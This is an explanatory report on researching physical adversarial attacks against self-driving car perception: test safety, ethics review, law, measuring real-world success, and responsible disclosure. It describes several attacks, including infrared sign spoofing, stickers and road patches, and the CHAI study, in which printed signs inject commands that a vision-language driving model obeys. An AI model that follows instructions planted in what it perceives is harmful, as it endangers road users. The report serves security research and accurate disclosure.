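A group can test an attack at full size with stationary equipment. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used infrared light to make software misread or miss traffic signs. The attack worked every time in all five scenarios in a basement, and then 80% to 100% of the time in a parking lot. They used a camera that was not part of a car. A group with access to a production vehicle can park it, secure the brakes and observe the output of its own sensors and software. This gives better evidence about the product, although it cannot show how the car would respond at speed.

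The main danger in a stationary test is to people's eyes. Infrared light is invisible, so a person exposed to it does not blink or turn away, and nobody nearby can see where the beam is going. Zimmer and colleagues avoided lasers and pointed out that the lasers used in earlier work could be a safety hazard. A strong infrared lamp also needs care at close range. These precautions are also necessary in a laboratory test with a miniature car, because the light source is still full-size.

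### Closed roads

Zimmer and colleagues then drove past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h. At the higher speed, the attack still worked in 84% to 98% of the video frames, depending on the scenario. For safety reasons, they did not drive faster, so their results don't show how well the attack works at the speeds of most main roads.

The reason for the limit is easy to calculate. If a car travels at speed v, the safety operator needs time t to react, and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the stopping distance is

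d = v × t + v² / (2a).

A car stops in about 17 metres from 30 km/h and about 45 metres from 60 km/h, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared (illustrative values). A team that doubles the test speed therefore has to keep a much longer stretch of road clear, and a collision releases four times the energy.

Lou and colleagues tested their attack on closed roads in an industrial park, with special permission. Three people were responsible for safety: one operated the test vehicle, another watched for pedestrians and traffic and held a remote emergency brake, and the third handled the attack equipment. One version of the attack used a strong light, and the person who positioned it also had to keep it out of pedestrians' eyes.

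The vehicle drove through eight places where the road was asymmetric and recorded images with and without the attack. The group then ran the mapping model on those images. In the version meant to hide a turn, the light succeeded at all eight places and a printed board at seven, though the model had got one of the eight wrong even without an attack. In the version meant to make the road appear to turn too early, the light succeeded at three places and the board at two. Because the group was evaluating recorded images, it didn't need to let a false map steer the car. This removed the worst hazard, but it also means the road tests measured only the attack's effect on the map, not on the vehicle's behaviour.

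Pedestrians were present even though the test site was closed. The group also ran the attack while people crossed the road and while another vehicle passed, to see whether traffic would disrupt it. The paper's ethics section doesn't explain who these people were or whether they had agreed to take part. There is little to object to if they were colleagues, but if they were employees of the park who happened to be passing, the group was experimenting around people without asking them.

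The division of work was mostly sensible. The person watching for danger also controlled the brake, so nobody had to shout a warning before the car could be stopped. It seems less wise to have the person aiming the light also watch that it doesn't shine in anyone's eyes, because aiming takes attention. A remote brake depends on its radio link, and a well-designed one stops the car if the link fails.

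*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with stricter limits on who could be present. The researchers attacked the same kind of mapping model with patterns on the surface of a private road belonging to their university. The university's police and facilities departments approved the test. The researchers closed the section to all other traffic, marked it off with cones and wore high-visibility vests. They used temporary markings and swept them off after each pass.

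They also chose markings that a human driver would notice more easily than the faint textures their software had generated. This was safer, but the markings only roughly copied the attack under study. The model still made the predicted kind of error, and the group called the result a proof of concept rather than a measurement. Such compromises are common in closed-road tests, and researchers should report them with the success rate, as this group did.

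### Public roads

Wang and colleagues altered nothing on public roads. They drove in normal traffic with a camera on the roof, recorded about 20 minutes of footage and ran the mapping model on it afterwards. The model missed road edges near strong shadows and drew others that did not exist. The drive exposed other road users to no more than one additional car, and it showed that such errors also occur in ordinary driving, which a test on a closed road could not have shown. It could not show that anyone can cause the errors deliberately, so the group needed the private road to test that.

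The remaining risk of passive recording is to privacy. Wang and colleagues did not record sound, and they blurred the faces and number plates in the images they released. In the European Union, images that show faces or number plates are normally personal data, so a group that films there has legal duties even if it never touches a sign.

Testing an attack in public traffic can endanger other road users. The best-known example in car security, which did not involve perception, is from July 2015. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile phone network to take control of a Jeep on a highway in St. Louis, with the journalist Andy Greenberg at the wheel. They disabled the accelerator, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in fast traffic on a stretch without a hard shoulder. Greenberg, who described the experience in Wired, had agreed to the experiment, but the drivers behind him had not.

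Researchers can test an attack on a production vehicle at a test track, with trained drivers acting as traffic. A public road adds other road users who behave unpredictably, but a test there could prove very little that a track test could not. Attacking a passing robotaxi would be even worse than other public tests, because its passengers are not allowed to steer and the researchers cannot stop the car.

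### What ethics boards and conferences ask

Universities have boards that review research on people, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. American federal rules define a human subject, roughly, as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or from identifiable private data. A pedestrian who walks past a test car is not a human subject if the researchers collect nothing about them. A board can therefore lack authority over a road test that could injure bystanders, even though it can require approval for a harmless survey of drivers.

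Institutional review boards (IRBs) may also lack the knowledge to judge such a test. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues of ethics rules at the four leading security conferences, cites earlier work that found that IRBs lacked technical expertise. Neither Lou and colleagues nor Zimmer and colleagues mention a review board in their ethics sections. Wang and colleagues write that they collected no data on human subjects. They relied on the campus police and facilities staff, who probably know more than an IRB about closing a road.

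The conferences where researchers publish have partly filled this gap. For 2027, the NDSS Symposium tells authors whose work "may put humans at risk" that they should disclose whether it had an ethics review and discuss how they handled the concerns. It warns that an exemption from an IRB may not be enough. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics board drawn from the programme committee, and the committee can reject the paper regardless of its scientific merit.

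VehicleSec, a smaller symposium on vehicle security, has a similar rule. In USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Call for Papers*, the organisers also expect authors to address the harm that conducting the research could cause, the safety measures they took, and the burdens they imposed on others. That covers bystanders in principle. The call has no specific rules for road tests, such as who must be able to stop the vehicle or what counts as a closed road, although this symposium would be the obvious place for them.

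USENIX, the association behind VehicleSec, has repeatedly changed the ethics rules for its larger conference, the USENIX Security Symposium. It made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, this surprised many authors, and the symposium rejected more than 20% of first-round submissions, mainly because they lacked the section. For 2026, USENIX required an appendix that analysed the effects on everyone with a stake in the research, or justified another approach. In the University of Edinburgh lecture *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, Li (2026) quotes the rule as including "the research team and society at large". According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors also had to attest that they believed they had done the research ethically.

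The 2027 rules, as revised on 7 July (USENIX, 2026), no longer require the appendix. USENIX still strongly encourages one, and reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and may recommend rejection. USENIX expects established research methods to need only limited analysis and wants to reserve serious effort for new or substantial risks.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too much regulation encourages mere compliance, such as authors having a language model write the section. But the new approach depends on somebody noticing that a test was risky, and a reviewer could easily treat a road test as routine because attacks on perception are now an established research topic.

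Ethics sections vary widely in how much they tell a reviewer. Zimmer and colleagues wrote that they took "meticulous precautions" and complied with all safety regulations, which may well be true, but a reader cannot check it. Readers can better assess specific details, such as cones, a named authority that gave permission, and a person with a brake.

The more serious weakness is that conference reviewers see the paper only after the car has driven. Rejecting it can punish a dangerous test and deter the next group, but cannot prevent the test itself. Hantke and colleagues discuss two proposals for earlier review. Researchers could register their plans before they begin, as medical researchers do, or several institutions could share a review board with the necessary expertise. For road tests, such a board could probably work from one page stating the location, top speed, stopping arrangements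 and people present.

### American law on examining a car

The same precautions affect a researcher's legal position. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted software, even in a car they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. An exemption for security research on vehicles took effect in October 2016. The Librarian last renewed the general exemption for security research in October 2024, and it will lapse in October 2027 unless it is renewed again.

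The exemption applies to software on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner has agreed. The research must take place in "an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and its results must be used mainly to improve security or safety. The exemption does not cover distributing tools for breaking the locks, and it gives no protection under other laws.

Many perception studies do not need the exemption. Zimmer and colleagues worked only with open-source models and datasets, and shining a light at a camera does not require breaking a digital lock. The exemption matters when a group wants to extract the model from a production car and test it.

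The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. It also forbids knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Researchers can authorise tests on their own car, but not on the company servers it communicates with.

If researchers deceive somebody else's car, their legal position is uncertain. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data, and a false LiDAR reading could arguably qualify. But a sticker on a sign transmits nothing in the usual sense. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Ryan Calo and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the stop-sign stickers, concluded that the law was unclear and worried that this could deter legitimate research.

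In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Its definition of that research closely follows the one in the copyright exemption for security research, including the condition that testing be designed to avoid harm. A researcher who tests on an empty road under a written safety plan is therefore in a better position than one who experiments in traffic. However, the policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. The department can withdraw it without Congress, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

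### European and British law

The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentional access and serious interference "without right". The owner's permission generally removes this liability, as it does in America. The directive contains no general exemption for researchers. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers, but only in its preamble, which is not binding.

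The result varies from country to country. Belgium has protected researchers since 2023 if they meet certain conditions, which include reporting promptly to the national cybersecurity authority and not publishing without its consent. Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. A group that tests in two countries may need two legal opinions. (The United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity does not help, because it imposes duties on manufacturers and gives researchers no rights.)

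Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 criminalises unauthorised access whatever the motive, and sets heavier penalties for unauthorised acts that create a risk of serious damage to human welfare. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Until such a defence is in force, a British researcher who lacks the owner's permission has to rely on prosecutors' judgement of the public interest.

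### Road signs and lasers

Older laws unrelated to computers may pose the greater legal risk to someone who tests in public. California's Vehicle Code forbids anyone without lawful authority to attach any material to an official traffic sign. A researcher who sticks a pattern on a stop sign without that authority breaks this law even if no car misreads the sign. The code also forbids unofficial signs that imitate official ones in view of a highway, so a researcher can legally put up an imitation sign on private land only if drivers on the highway can't see it.

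In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to place things on a road, interfere with a motor vehicle, or interfere directly or indirectly with traffic equipment, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Lou and colleagues kept their attack at the roadside partly because objects on the road often violate traffic regulations. A roadside attack might still be an offence under the Act, since a light that blinds a car's camera could count as interfering with the vehicle.

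Laws on laser misuse don't clearly cover attacks on self-driving cars. The United Kingdom's Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 makes it an offence to shine a laser at a vehicle if the beam dazzles or distracts the person in control, or is likely to. Parliament was thinking mainly of pilots. An infrared beam that spoofs a LiDAR is invisible to the driver and might distract nobody, and a robotaxi may have no person in control. The US federal offence of aiming a laser pointer covers only aircraft, which leaves cars to state law. A prosecutor could still bring charges for general offences such as endangerment, so researchers can't assume that testing on passing traffic is lawful.

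### Volkswagen v Garcia

A researcher can also test safely and still end up in court over the paper. In 2013 Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands were preparing to present a paper at the USENIX Security Symposium. It described weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, the system many car immobilisers use to check that the right key is present before the engine starts. According to Radboud, the researchers had told the chip's manufacturer about the weaknesses nine months before the planned publication.

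Volkswagen, whose group used the system in several brands, applied to the High Court in London together with Thales, the company behind the algorithm. They wanted the algorithm left out but did not object to all of the research. The researchers refused to remove it because they thought readers needed it to follow and check the work.

The case depended on where the algorithm had come from. The researchers had worked it out from software sold on the internet. Volkswagen and Thales argued that the software's makers must have obtained the secret improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. Mr Justice Birss thought the argument likely to succeed at trial. He contrasted the researchers' method with buying the chip and taking it apart, which would have been legitimate. He weighed academic free speech against the risk that criminals would use the paper to steal cars, and on 25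 June he granted an interim injunction. The researchers withdrew the paper from that summer's symposium.

An interim injunction preserves the status quo until trial and does not decide who is right. After negotiations, the paper appeared at the same symposium in August 2015, with one sentence removed. The two-year delay may have given the companies time to act, but it also kept car owners from learning the details of a weakness that could affect their vehicles.

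Most researchers who attack perception systems are less exposed to such a claim because they use open models and their own measurements, so they have no stolen secret to reveal. Since 2018, British and EU trade-secret rules have also generally allowed people to learn a secret by studying or testing a product they lawfully possess, unless a valid contract forbids it. A group that worked from a leaked copy of a carmaker's model would be in much the same position as Garcia and his colleagues, even if it tested its attack on a carefully closed road.

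## Establishing what the test shows about vehicles on the road

After testing an attack safely, researchers still have to work out what the result means for the cars people use. Most report model-level success, which is how often the attack made a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. System-level success means that the attack changed what the whole vehicle reported or did. An attack can succeed against a model without affecting the vehicle, and one that seldom succeeds against a model may still succeed against a vehicle nearly every time.

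### Between the model and the vehicle

Carmakers rarely let outsiders see their models, so researchers usually design an attack on an open model and then try it on the real car. This is called a transfer attack, and it works only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. The models may have been trained on different images, and the car's camera may record colour and fine detail differently from the researchers' camera.

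Other sensors may contradict the camera's error. Ismail quotes an example from Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, in which the camera, radar and LiDAR vote on whether to brake and the majority wins. If an attack hid a pedestrian from the camera alone, the radar and LiDAR would outvote it and the car would brake. But radar and LiDAR can't detect the words on a sign, so voting helps little when the camera misreads them.

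The error also has to last, because a camera takes many pictures a second and a mistake in only one of them may disappear before it reaches the planning software. Tracking software commonly waits until an object has appeared in several pictures before reporting it, and keeps tracking the object for a short time after the detector loses it.

Even a lasting error may not change how the car drives. Ismail writes that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. That is plausible if the sensors detect the other car in time, but this safeguard would not help much at a junction where a parked van blocks the view. In some cars the software only displays the sign on the dashboard, and the driver decides what to do.

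Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of working on the unknown model. If it does, it has a 70% chance of getting past the other sensors, then a 70% chance of lasting long enough, and then a 70% chance of changing the car's plan. The chance that it affects the car's driving is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the company knows the real ones. Some vehicle software also makes errors worse instead of filtering them out. Researchers therefore cannot calculate system-level success from a model-level result and have to test the vehicle.

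### Four cars and thirty combinations

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which a group from the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University presented at the 2025 NDSS Symposium, is the best evidence so far on how well these attacks work on cars that people can buy. Almost all earlier studies used academic models. The few that included a commercial system tested only one vehicle model each, and sometimes did not identify it.

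The group chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and attacks by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). According to the group, these were the only hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on models whose internals the attacker did not know. They were therefore the most likely to succeed against a commercial car.

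The researchers used two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to prepare each attack for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They then printed the attacks and tested them on four vehicle models from the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They listed a fifth, untested model to conceal which four they had tested. They ran the tests outdoors on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, three times for each combination of attack, detector, sign and vehicle, and counted an attack as failed if the car displayed the sign correctly.

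The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of one car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Jia and colleagues had reported success against a commercial system in 2022, but in the new tests their result did not generalise to other vehicles.

The 6.67% figure is an average of very different results and does not describe any of the cars. The vulnerable model's stop-sign function failed in every run of two combinations, while the group found no failures in the other functions. The researchers concluded that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable to transfer attacks than academic models.

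Three runs for each pairing of attack and car are also too few to show that the pairing is harmless. An attack that worked half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The 84 unsuccessful runs are stronger evidence when taken together. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, all 84 would fail only about 1% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that these attacks rarely work under the conditions tested, but much weaker evidence about any single pairing.

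The group estimated that the systems it tested made up at least 33.2% of those sold in the United States in 2023. None of the vehicles was a robotaxi. The tests also measured only what the car displayed. If a stop sign is missing from the dashboard, the attack is a system-level success because the display is wrong, but the tests did not show whether any car would have driven through a junction without stopping.

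### A sign the car remembers

The attacks did so badly partly because of a feature the group had not expected. When the researchers briefly showed each car a stop sign, hid it and waited a minute, three of the four cars still displayed the sign. These cars stored the sign's type and location until they had passed the place where it stood. The group calls this spatial memorisation, and it retains an object much longer than ordinary tracking does.

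Carmakers presumably designed the memory for ordinary traffic, in which a lorry can block the camera's view of a sign the car has already detected. It also makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack fails if the camera detects the sign even once before the car reaches it.

The slides for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* give an example in which a car approaches a sign, and the attack always fails during the far half of the approach but always works during the near half. Averaging over the whole approach gives a success rate of 50%. For a car that remembers signs it has detected, the true success rate for hiding a real sign is 0%, because the car stored the sign while it was far away. The rate for making the car detect a false sign is 100%, because one detection is enough.

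The same reasoning applies to any number of detection moments. Suppose the car has n opportunities to detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires success every time:

P(hide) = pⁿ

An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten moments therefore hides the sign in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. A false sign has to succeed only once:

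P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the car has a 20% chance of storing the false sign at each of ten moments, it stores the sign in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of approaches. An attack that looks weak in a laboratory can therefore be more dangerous than one that looks strong.

Real detection moments are not independent, because the printed pattern stays the same throughout an approach and the light changes little. An attack that works at one moment will therefore probably work at the next. If the moments were perfectly correlated, the two chances would be 90% and 20%, the same as for a single moment. The true values probably lie between these figures and the calculated ones if p stays constant as the car approaches. But p may well vary with distance, which would make hiding the sign harder. In the group's example, an attack that always failed from far away could not hide the sign.

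The group estimates the number of moments by dividing the length of the approach by the distance the car covers in the time it needs to store a sign, so a car at 30 mph has a sixth as many moments as one at 5 mph. If p is 0.9, an attack that has to succeed at 60 moments works about 0.2% of the time, and one that has to succeed at ten works about 35% of the time. The low test speed may therefore have helped the cars resist, and the 6.67% could underestimate the attack's success rate at normal speeds. But faster driving could also blur the pattern and reduce p, so only a faster test could show whether the rate would be higher.

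The group used its formulas to reassess earlier attacks. For attackers with full knowledge of the model, the success rate fell from about 56% to about 7% once the calculation included the memory. The success rate for hiding attacks transferred to an unknown model was about 13%. One improvement in attack design that had appeared to add more than 20 percentage points added about one by the new measure. The choice of measure can therefore account for much of the gap between laboratory and commercial results, even before one considers differences between the models.

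The road tests covered only hiding attacks, and these calculations show that this is their largest gap. According to the group's own theory, getting a false sign past the memory is at least as easy as hiding a real one and can be far easier. The researchers did not try any on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure does not measure the risk from false signs. Two of them have since worked on false signs with other colleagues. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make sign-recognition models mistake a pattern that looks harmless to people for a real traffic sign.

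### Signs that give the car instructions

In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a different type of driving software, one that uses a vision-language model. Their attack puts readable words in front of the model's camera, and the model treats them as an instruction. The work comes from Alvaro Cardenas's group, whose miniature car the previous section described.

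For the driving test, the group used DriveLM, a research system that sends six camera images to a vision-language model, prompts it with a series of questions about the scene and then prompts it for what the car should do. The model's mistake is unusual because it often reads the sign correctly and detects the pedestrians, but gives the sign too much weight. Since the same model describes the scene and chooses the action, it is hard to say whether its perception or its planning has failed.

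The researchers edited misleading signs into photographs from the nuScenes recordings and counted an attack as successful when the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. When DriveLM ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 81.8% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was almost the same on photographs the researchers had not used to design the signs, so the attack did not depend on knowing the exact picture. The rate was much lower on InternVL, an open model.

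| Test | Model | Attacker's answer without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs not used in the design | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Driving photographs not used in the design | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Miniature car | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% to 93% |
| Miniature car | InternVL | 17% | 42% to 54% |

The results without a sign are important because these models can give different answers to the same picture. On the photographs, InternVL chose the attacker's answer a third of the time when there was no sign. The sign raised that rate by about 18 percentage points, but each of the two rates has a margin of error of about 15 points, so this is weak evidence of an effect. The effect on GPT-4o is clear.

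The photograph stays the same whatever the model answers. If the model recommends driving into a crossing, the test cannot show whether it would have changed its recommendation half a second later or whether another system would have braked. The group ran one test in which decisions affected what happened next, using a simulated drone that chose where to land. It ran no such test with a full-sized car, even in simulation.

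The miniature car test gives better evidence that the attack works with printed signs, a real camera and changing light. A second small vehicle blocked the car's path, so the correct answer was to stop. Burbano and colleagues define success in this test as a command that makes the car drive forward and collide. But they describe their evaluation in terms of photographs from the car's point of view, so it is unclear how often the car hit anything. The percentages are probably best read as the share of wrong commands.

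The attacker in the study can also query the same model beforehand and knows the developer's standing instructions to it. The group argues that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation. That may be true, but nobody has shown it for a robotaxi company.

The researchers tested no production vehicles. They used general-purpose models because, they write, commercial autonomous vehicles allow people to install them. To support this, they cite a description of PX4, autopilot software best known for its use in drones. They left models trained specially for driving to future work, although they doubt that such training alone would remove the weakness.

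The study shows that a general-purpose model put in charge of driving may follow a stranger's sign even when it has detected the danger. This finding is useful to a company deciding how much control to give such a model. A source at a self-driving company told Ismail that vision-language models had not yet been solely in control of a production car.

### How research photographs became driverless cars

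The exaggeration began with UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). It gives "81.8% success on driverless cars", although the driving tests it describes used photographs and a small robotic car in a university building. A careful reader could spot the problem, but a journalist in a hurry is more likely to copy the statistic than to compare it with the description of the method.

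Several outlets then reported the research model's results as results from self-driving cars. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* reported that experts had found self-driving cars "can be misled" by instructions on signs. A summary on the website of SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, reported that the researchers had tricked self-driving cars into ignoring stop signs. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o recommended a left turn in a scene with a stop sign, but no car was involved. The Decoder correctly named DriveLM, but called it an "autonomous driving system" and did not mention that the group had tested no production vehicle. It also described the hallway used for the miniature car as "actual field conditions".

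An article in Italy's MotorBox opened by asking whether an altered sign could make a self-driving car ignore pedestrians, and answered yes. It then described a car approaching a junction and receiving an order to turn, which readers would naturally take for a road test. Further down, it explained clearly that the study does not prove that cars on sale are vulnerable, because the researchers tested general-purpose models rather than carmakers' own systems.

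heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* has a similar contrast between its headline, in which the autonomous car runs over pedestrians, and the lines below it, which explain that researchers have only simulated this so far. Ismail's headline was alarming too. But he had asked people in the industry whether the attack would work today, and he passed on their doubts. Mobileye, for example, told him it didn't see an issue for its own system, which combines several models.

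Some errors were simpler. Landes, in *Researchers Show Self-Driving Cars Can Be Tricked by a Simple Printed Sign*, put a 95% success rate for "AI vehicles" under the headline, but that figure came from a drone-tracking test in which the software mistook a civilian car for a police car. Labroots (2026) presented CHAI, which is an attack, as a defence that had identified incoming attacks.

Landes also made claims about both danger and safety that the study doesn't support. Near the start, Landes says the discovery should make readers think twice about a Waymo ride, and later that their current car "remains safe". The researchers didn't test a Waymo or any reader's current car.

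### What exaggeration and false reassurance cost

A reader who takes the Waymo warning seriously may drive instead. If robotaxis have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, as the insurance study in an earlier section found, that reader has accepted the familiar and probably larger risk of driving to avoid an untested one. One cancelled ride hardly matters, but many readers may make the same choice, and the researchers who supplied the statistic share some responsibility for it.

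Exaggeration also makes a finding easier for companies to dismiss. If the public claim is that a sign can hijack a self-driving car, a company whose cars don't run on a vision-language model can truthfully deny it, without having to discuss whether its next model will have the weakness. Engineers may also spend weeks testing the wrong component because a report described a planning error as a sensor failure. After this happens a few times, they are likely to take the next warning less seriously, even if it is accurate.

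Understatement leaves people exposed to a risk they could have avoided. A newspaper could defensibly report the commercial study as "attacks on road signs fail 93% of the time", but the owner of the vulnerable car would reasonably conclude from this that the stop-sign display was reliable. All cars of that model with the same software probably share the weakness, so the report would completely mislead a large group of drivers, though it would be roughly right for everyone else.

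A company can make the same mistake when it ranks its repairs. A team that sees that an attack succeeded in 6.67% of tests may postpone the repair until it is no longer cheap. Another common error is to treat an untested vehicle as safe. MotorBox avoided this by writing that the study did not prove that cars on sale were vulnerable, without claiming that they were safe.

In public, overstatement probably does more damage than understatement, because most readers cannot check the claim and will remember the headline. In a private report to a company, understatement is usually worse, because the company's engineers can examine the data and discount an exaggerated claim, but they may never investigate a problem that was understated.

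### Wording a claim

An accurate claim identifies the system, the setting, the measure of success and the important things the researchers did not test. A general form is:

> In [setting], [type of attack] made [system and version] [produce the measured result] in [number] of [number] trials, compared with [number] without the attack. The researchers did not test [vehicles, conditions or later effects that readers might assume].

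For CHAI, a short version would be:

The research system DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, chose the attacker's driving action about 82% of the time when researchers edited misleading signs into recorded driving photographs, compared with 2% without the signs. The researchers also tested a miniature car, but they did not test a production vehicle or whether a full-sized car's other sensors and software would have prevented a crash.

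For the commercial study, the claim needs the exception as well as the average:

Researchers tested printed attacks on four car models in daylight at 5 mph. The attacks kept a road sign off the car's display in 6 of 90 runs. All six successes involved stop signs on one model, which failed to display the sign in every run of two of the combinations tested. The researchers did not test false signs, higher speeds, robotaxis or whether a car would have failed to stop.

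The counts show how small the experiment was, which readers can't tell from "100%" alone. The claim should also state any assumption about the attacker that the result depends on, such as full access to the model, and whether the vehicle had driver assistance or automated driving.

Adding "could" or "may" to a headline does not replace a description of what was tested. "Self-driving cars could be hijacked by a printed sign" is hedged, but readers still cannot tell that the experiment used photographs. "Misleading signs fool a research driving model" is shorter and identifies what the researchers tested. A group that gives its press office a headline like this might see it published. If the test's limits appear only in the eighth paragraph, as in some coverage of CHAI, many readers will never reach them.

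## Reporting the vulnerability to those who can act on it

An accurate claim does little good until it reaches someone who can change the vehicles. The sensor, detection model, car and robotaxi service involved in a perception attack may each come from a different company. Often the researchers have tested only an open model that may resemble these companies' products.

### Finding the recipients

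Zimmer and colleagues used infrared light to make software misread traffic signs. They reported the vulnerability to the carmakers Mercedes and Tesla, to Mobileye, which supplies perception systems to carmakers, and to Sony and OnSemi, which make the image sensors in the two cameras the group had used. The group chose companies whose systems resembled the one it had assumed, in which the camera has no infrared filter.

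Each of these companies controls a different part of the problem. A sensor maker could add a filter, but the camera would perform worse at night. A perception supplier could add a check for suspicious patterns, and a carmaker could decide how much the car relies on the camera. If the group had written only to Sony, Sony could truthfully have replied that its sensor was detecting infrared light as designed.

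| Recipient | What it can do | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor maker | Change which signals the sensor accepts, and tell customers which units are affected | The false signal enters at the sensor |
| Perception supplier | Retrain the model or add checks around it | The model misinterprets accurate data |
| Vehicle maker | Test the whole car, update it or recall it | The attack might affect cars on sale |
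| Fleet operator | Search its driving records for the attack, and restrict or withdraw vehicles | The attack might affect a driverless service |
| Open-source maintainer | Correct the public code and warn projects that use it | The researchers tested that code |
| Coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Pass the report to many companies and help them agree on a plan | There are many recipients, or one does not answer |
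| Industry sharing body | Warn its member companies | The weakness is common to a method or type of sensor |
| Road-safety regulator | Investigate, and require a recall if necessary | The danger is serious and the company will not act |

The best first contact is whoever is responsible for the system the researchers tested. For an open-source project, that means its maintainers, preferably by private message. Many projects discuss bugs on a public page, and posting an attack there is full disclosure, though perhaps unintentional.

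Finding the other companies that might be affected is harder. Spring and colleagues point out that no list shows which products use which machine-learning algorithms or models. Researchers have to work from patents, technical documents and advertising, so they will miss some companies and contact others unnecessarily. Contacting more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the details (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 5% with five recipients and 27% with 31. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending a general description first and giving the details only to companies that ask for them.

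Carmakers set up the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC) in 2015 as the American car industry's body for sharing information. It can warn many companies at once, including suppliers the researchers don't know about. But companies outside the organisation may not get the warning, and the researchers may never learn who read it. Reporting to Auto-ISAC is therefore best done in addition to reporting to companies directly.

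In the United States, a manufacturer must notify the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. NHTSA said in 2016 that a software vulnerability can be such a defect. Researchers should ask the agency for a confidential contact rather than send attack details through its ordinary complaint form, because it publishes the complaints it receives.

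### What a useful report contains

The company's engineers will first want to know whether their product is affected. The researchers usually cannot tell them, so the report has to include enough detail for the engineers to find out themselves.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows why different recipients need different information. The researchers attacked lane centring in OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. A road patch disguised as dirt made the software steer out of the lane in over 97.5% of tests on recorded driving data. In a simulator, the attack succeeded from all 18 starting positions.

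The researchers also ran OpenPilot in a Toyota Camry on a little-used dead-end road. They fed the false lane data directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. Toyota's collision warning sounded in five of them, and its automatic emergency braking never activated.

OpenPilot's developers would mainly need the lane-detection results from this study. Toyota would need to know that its emergency braking did not prevent any of the collisions. Another carmaker could do little with either result, but it could run the attack images through its own lane detector. All of them would need to know that, as the project's website states, the group never tested the complete attack, from patch to collision, on a real vehicle. Without that information, "ten collisions in ten runs" would mislead engineers about what happened.

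A useful report therefore includes:

- the claim itself, worded as the previous section described, with any assumptions about the attacker;
- images or sensor recordings with which the company can repeat the test on its own system;
- any mitigation they tried, with its failures and side effects;
- who else they have told and what is already public;
- the date on which they hope to publish, and a person who will answer questions.

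Researchers tend to be optimistic about their own mitigations. Zimmer and colleagues sent the companies a proposed defence along with the attack, which is good practice. In stationary tests, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%. On images from a moving car, a more important test for a carmaker, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time, and the defence also rejected some genuine signs.

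### Confirming that the report has arrived

Some companies publish a security contact in a file called security.txt on their website. Others use a reporting platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. If neither exists, the researchers can look for a security page on the company's website, then try contacting an engineer they know or a coordinator.

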